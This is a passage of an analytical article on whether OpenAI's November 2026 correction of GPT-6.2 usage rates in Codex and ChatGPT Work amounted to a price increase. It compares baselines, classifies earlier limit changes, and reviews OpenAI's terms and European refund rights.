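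Still, a Pro subscription pays for more than agent work. It includes deep research, image creation, memory and file uploads, none of which the correction reduced. OpenAI also avoids promising a quantity of work, and warned Pro subscribers that doubling their allowance would not necessarily double the number of tasks they could complete. The first premise therefore describes people who subscribe mainly for Work and Codex well, but not people who mostly chat.

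Nobody disputes the second premise, since Sottiaux said as much in announcing the correction. The disagreement is about the third.

### Which comparison is fair

The main objection to calling the correction a price increase is that launch week was an unintended discount. If a shop's scales read too low for a week and the shop then repairs them, customers pay more for the same bag of apples, but the price per kilo has not changed. On this view, the corrected rate should be compared with the rate OpenAI intended, or with the rates for the models subscribers used before GPT-6.2.

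The result depends heavily on the starting point. The table compares the current effective price of a task on GPT-6.2 with four possible starting points. The last two rows use the earlier bug-fixing example and assume that the allowance follows the credit rates and that both versions use the same tokens.

| Compared with | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 in launch week | 40% higher | 25% higher |
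| GPT-6.2 at the rate OpenAI intended | No change | No change |
| GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol | About 35% lower | No change |
| The same older models on Pro 100, before OpenAI doubled its allowance | About 67% lower | 50% lower |

OpenAI's announcement that it had doubled the Pro 100 allowance names only the older models, so the change seems to have come before the release of GPT-6.2. OpenAI left the Plus allowance unchanged, so the last row does not apply to Plus subscribers.

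Using launch week as the baseline also has odd consequences. OpenAI once fixed a fault that used up Codex allowances too fast. If November's return to the intended rate was a price increase, that earlier fix was a price cut, even though it only gave subscribers what they had already paid for. Free resets cause a similar problem. minimaxir counted six automatic resets of the weekly allowance between 9 and 17 July, so almost any later week would look expensive to a heavy user by comparison.

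The first of two good replies to the objection is that OpenAI has never published the intended rate for included use. Subscribers therefore could not check in launch week whether OpenAI was counting their usage correctly. They also have to take OpenAI's word that the corrected rate is the one it intended at launch.

The second reply is that some people bought or upgraded a plan based on their experience in launch week. Subscribers do choose plans this way. For example, minimaxir moved from the $20 plan to the $100 plan partly because they kept reaching the five-hour limit, and wrote that very frequent resets would be a reason to move back down. Anyone who chose a plan this way between 17 and 24 November based the decision on an allowance that seemed larger than it was.

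Someone who bought a month of Pro on 18 November and used the whole allowance on Astra at a steady pace had about 7 days at the launch-week rate and 23 at the corrected one. If a day at the corrected rate covers one unit of work, that month covers 32.8 units, compared with 42 at the launch-week rate throughout and 30 at the corrected rate throughout. The buyer gets 22% less than they could have expected from launch week, but 9% more than OpenAI meant to sell them. On Sol, the figures are 15% less and 6% more. These figures leave out the free reset, which reduces the shortfall.

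The amounts can be large on the most expensive plan. The British subscriber in Gupta's article had paid £500 for Pro. If that was for one month and the subscriber used the full allowance on Astra, the £500 now covers work that would have used £357 worth of the plan at the launch-week rate, a difference of £143. The subscriber has a strong complaint if launch-week usage persuaded them to buy the plan. If they already had it before 17 November, they had chosen it for an older model, and the effective price on GPT-6 Astra is the better comparison.

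For people who already had a plan, the objection is stronger than the replies. They received a week of extra work and ended up with a rate that, on Astra at least, is probably better than their old one. The replies carry more weight for people who bought in launch week. But those buyers' complaint is really that OpenAI accidentally gave them a misleading impression of the product, which would be fair even if nobody called the correction a price increase.

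### Errors, promotions and cuts

The effective price can rise in the same way for different reasons. A company may correct an error, returning to the rate it had always meant to apply. It may end a promotion, withdrawing extra usage it had described as temporary. Or it may cut limits, reducing the usage it had meant to offer as a normal part of the plan. Subscribers can plan for the end of a promotion if they know the date, but not for the correction of an error they don't know about.

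OpenAI changed its limits often enough in 2026 to provide examples of all three.

| Change in 2026 | Effect on the effective price | What OpenAI had told subscribers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of double Codex usage on the $100 plan, 31 May | 100% higher | Temporary, with an end date | Ended promotion |
| More efficient GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Lower, by an unknown amount | Improvement on the way | None of the three |
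| Return of the five-hour limit on Plus, 25 August | Unchanged for a full week's use | Temporary, without an end date | Ended promotion |
| Planned reduction on Pro 200, September | Up to 100% higher | Announced by email, later cancelled | Cut in limits |
| GPT-6.2 correction, November | 40% higher on Astra, 25% on Sol | Nothing until after the fix | Corrected error |

The promotion on the $100 plan was the simplest case. The plan cost five times as much as Plus. *OpenAI Employee Clarifies Confusing Usage Limits for New ChatGPT Pro Subscription Plans* reports Sottiaux's explanation that it offered at least ten times the usage, including a temporary doubling. By July, minimaxir was describing the plan's capacity as five times that of Plus, so the doubling had evidently ended. The effective price had doubled, a much bigger rise than in November, but subscribers who had read the offer knew it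 was coming. Sottiaux had to explain the offer because not everyone had understood it.

The July problem seems to have come from how many tokens the model used, whereas the November error was a mistake in counting them. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Resets Usage Limits for ChatGPT Work and Codex Users*, OpenAI reset everyone's limits after feedback that GPT-5.6 Sol was using them up faster than expected. In a 12 July post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux announced changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, so that the same work would use less of the allowance, and said OpenAI would measure and share the effect.

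Subscribers disagreed about how fast GPT-5.6 Sol used the allowance. minimaxir found the rate about the same as on GPT-5.5, the previous model. In *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber found that Sol used either about as much as GPT-5.5 did at the time, or much more than GPT-5.5 had used before the new model came out. Both could be true if GPT-5.5 had itself started using the allowance faster, but differences in the subscriber's work could also explain them.

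OpenAI compensated users with a reset in July, as it did in November. The resets are weak evidence of how the company classifies either event, because it gives them for many reasons. It gave one in June after a day of service problems, and others to celebrate reaching another million users.

The five-hour limit is harder to express as a price. In the same post of 12 July, Sottiaux said OpenAI was "temporarily removing" the limit on Plus, Business and Pro. OpenAI restored it for Plus on 25 August, partly to manage demand on its servers. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*, Sottiaux also said the limit stops newer or more casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance in one session.

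That problem was real. In *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?* (2026), a subscriber complained that after a single session Codex told them to wait six days. OpenAI's staff found that the subscriber had used up the weekly allowance.

The return of the five-hour limit made the weekly allowance harder to use for people who work in long bursts, although each task still uses the same share of it. Suppose the weekly allowance is five times the five-hour one, which is the invented ratio used earlier. A Plus subscriber who works only on Saturdays, for ten hours, could use the whole weekly allowance in that time if there were no five-hour limit. With the limit, they can use only two five-hour allowances, or 40% of the weekly one. They still pay $20 a month, so each task costs them 2.5 times as much.

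OpenAI had called the change temporary but had not set an end date. One participant in the forum thread reported that the limit would return the next day, and later that OpenAI had postponed its return. Plus subscribers therefore knew the limit would come back, but had little time to prepare. OpenAI also reset their weekly allowance on the day the limit returned.

The reduction on Pro 200, which OpenAI later cancelled, was a cut in limits. For a time, new subscribers who did not qualify for the old terms paid the same $200 for half the higher allowance, which doubled the effective price of each task. OpenAI had not presented the higher allowance as a mistake or a temporary offer.

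Subscribers often cannot tell these causes apart. In *Codex limits spark frustration among subscribers*, a Plus user reports getting about 150 million tokens a week before 30 July and at most 50 million afterwards. This drop would triple the effective price per token, but a different model or a smaller share of cached input could also cause it. Another subscriber in the thread asked for a breakdown of usage that would show "whether this is a bug or a real change to the plan." TechRadar also blurred the distinction when it wrote on 1 December that OpenAI had "revised its usage policy for GPT-6.2", which sounds more like a cut than a correction.

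OpenAI says the November change corrected an error. The main evidence for this is that OpenAI gave different percentages for the two models and left the others unchanged, as one would expect if it had set up the new models incorrectly. But a company that wanted to cut limits quietly could do the same.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said in a statement quoted by Willison that it was keeping the weekly limits of its coding agent, Claude Code, 50% higher through 19 July. When an increase like that ends, the effective price of a task rises by 50%, more than it did on Astra in November. But Anthropic had described the extra usage as temporary and given an end date, so subscribers could do their heaviest work before then. If OpenAI had offered launch week's extra usage in this way, the effective price would still have risen by the same 40% and 25% when it ended, but probably with far fewer complaints.

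### What OpenAI's terms promise

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to Go, Plus and Pro subscribers outside Europe, require OpenAI to give at least 30 days' notice of an increase in subscription prices. The increase then takes effect at the next renewal, so that subscribers can cancel first. If the November correction counted as a price increase, OpenAI could not have applied it before 25 December. A subscriber whose plan renews on the 20th of each month would have kept the launch-week rate until 20 January.

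But the promise covers subscription prices, which did not change. OpenAI also promises 30 days' notice before it changes its terms in ways that seriously disadvantage users. It reserves the right to change its services without promising notice, and it does not guarantee that they will be free of errors. It would be hard to argue that these terms give users a right to the launch-week rate.

Subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have somewhat better terms. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of "changes that materially adversely impact you", without limiting this to changes in the terms. A subscriber could argue that counting usage 40% faster is such a change. OpenAI could answer that it restored the service it had meant to provide. The terms do not settle the question, because they do not mention usage allowances. OpenAI's *Service terms*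 (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, four days before the launch, do not mention them either.

OpenAI also tells European customers that it will make the exact nature of a subscription's benefits clear before they buy. That is hard to reconcile with its not publishing the size of the allowance, at least for people who subscribe mainly to use Work and Codex.

OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) make customers "solely responsible" for verifying that OpenAI has deducted the right amount from their purchased credits. Customers on a personal plan would have to check this using Codex's log files.

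The European cooling-off period is probably the most useful provision for people who bought in launch week. It lets customers cancel a subscription within 14 days of buying it, without giving a reason, and get a refund for the unused time. Someone who paid £500 for a month of Pro on 18 November had until 2 December to cancel. If they cancelled on 26 November, after reading about the correction, they would get back about £367. Outside Europe, OpenAI does not refund payments unless the law requires it, so a buyer in the US could normally only stop the next renewal.
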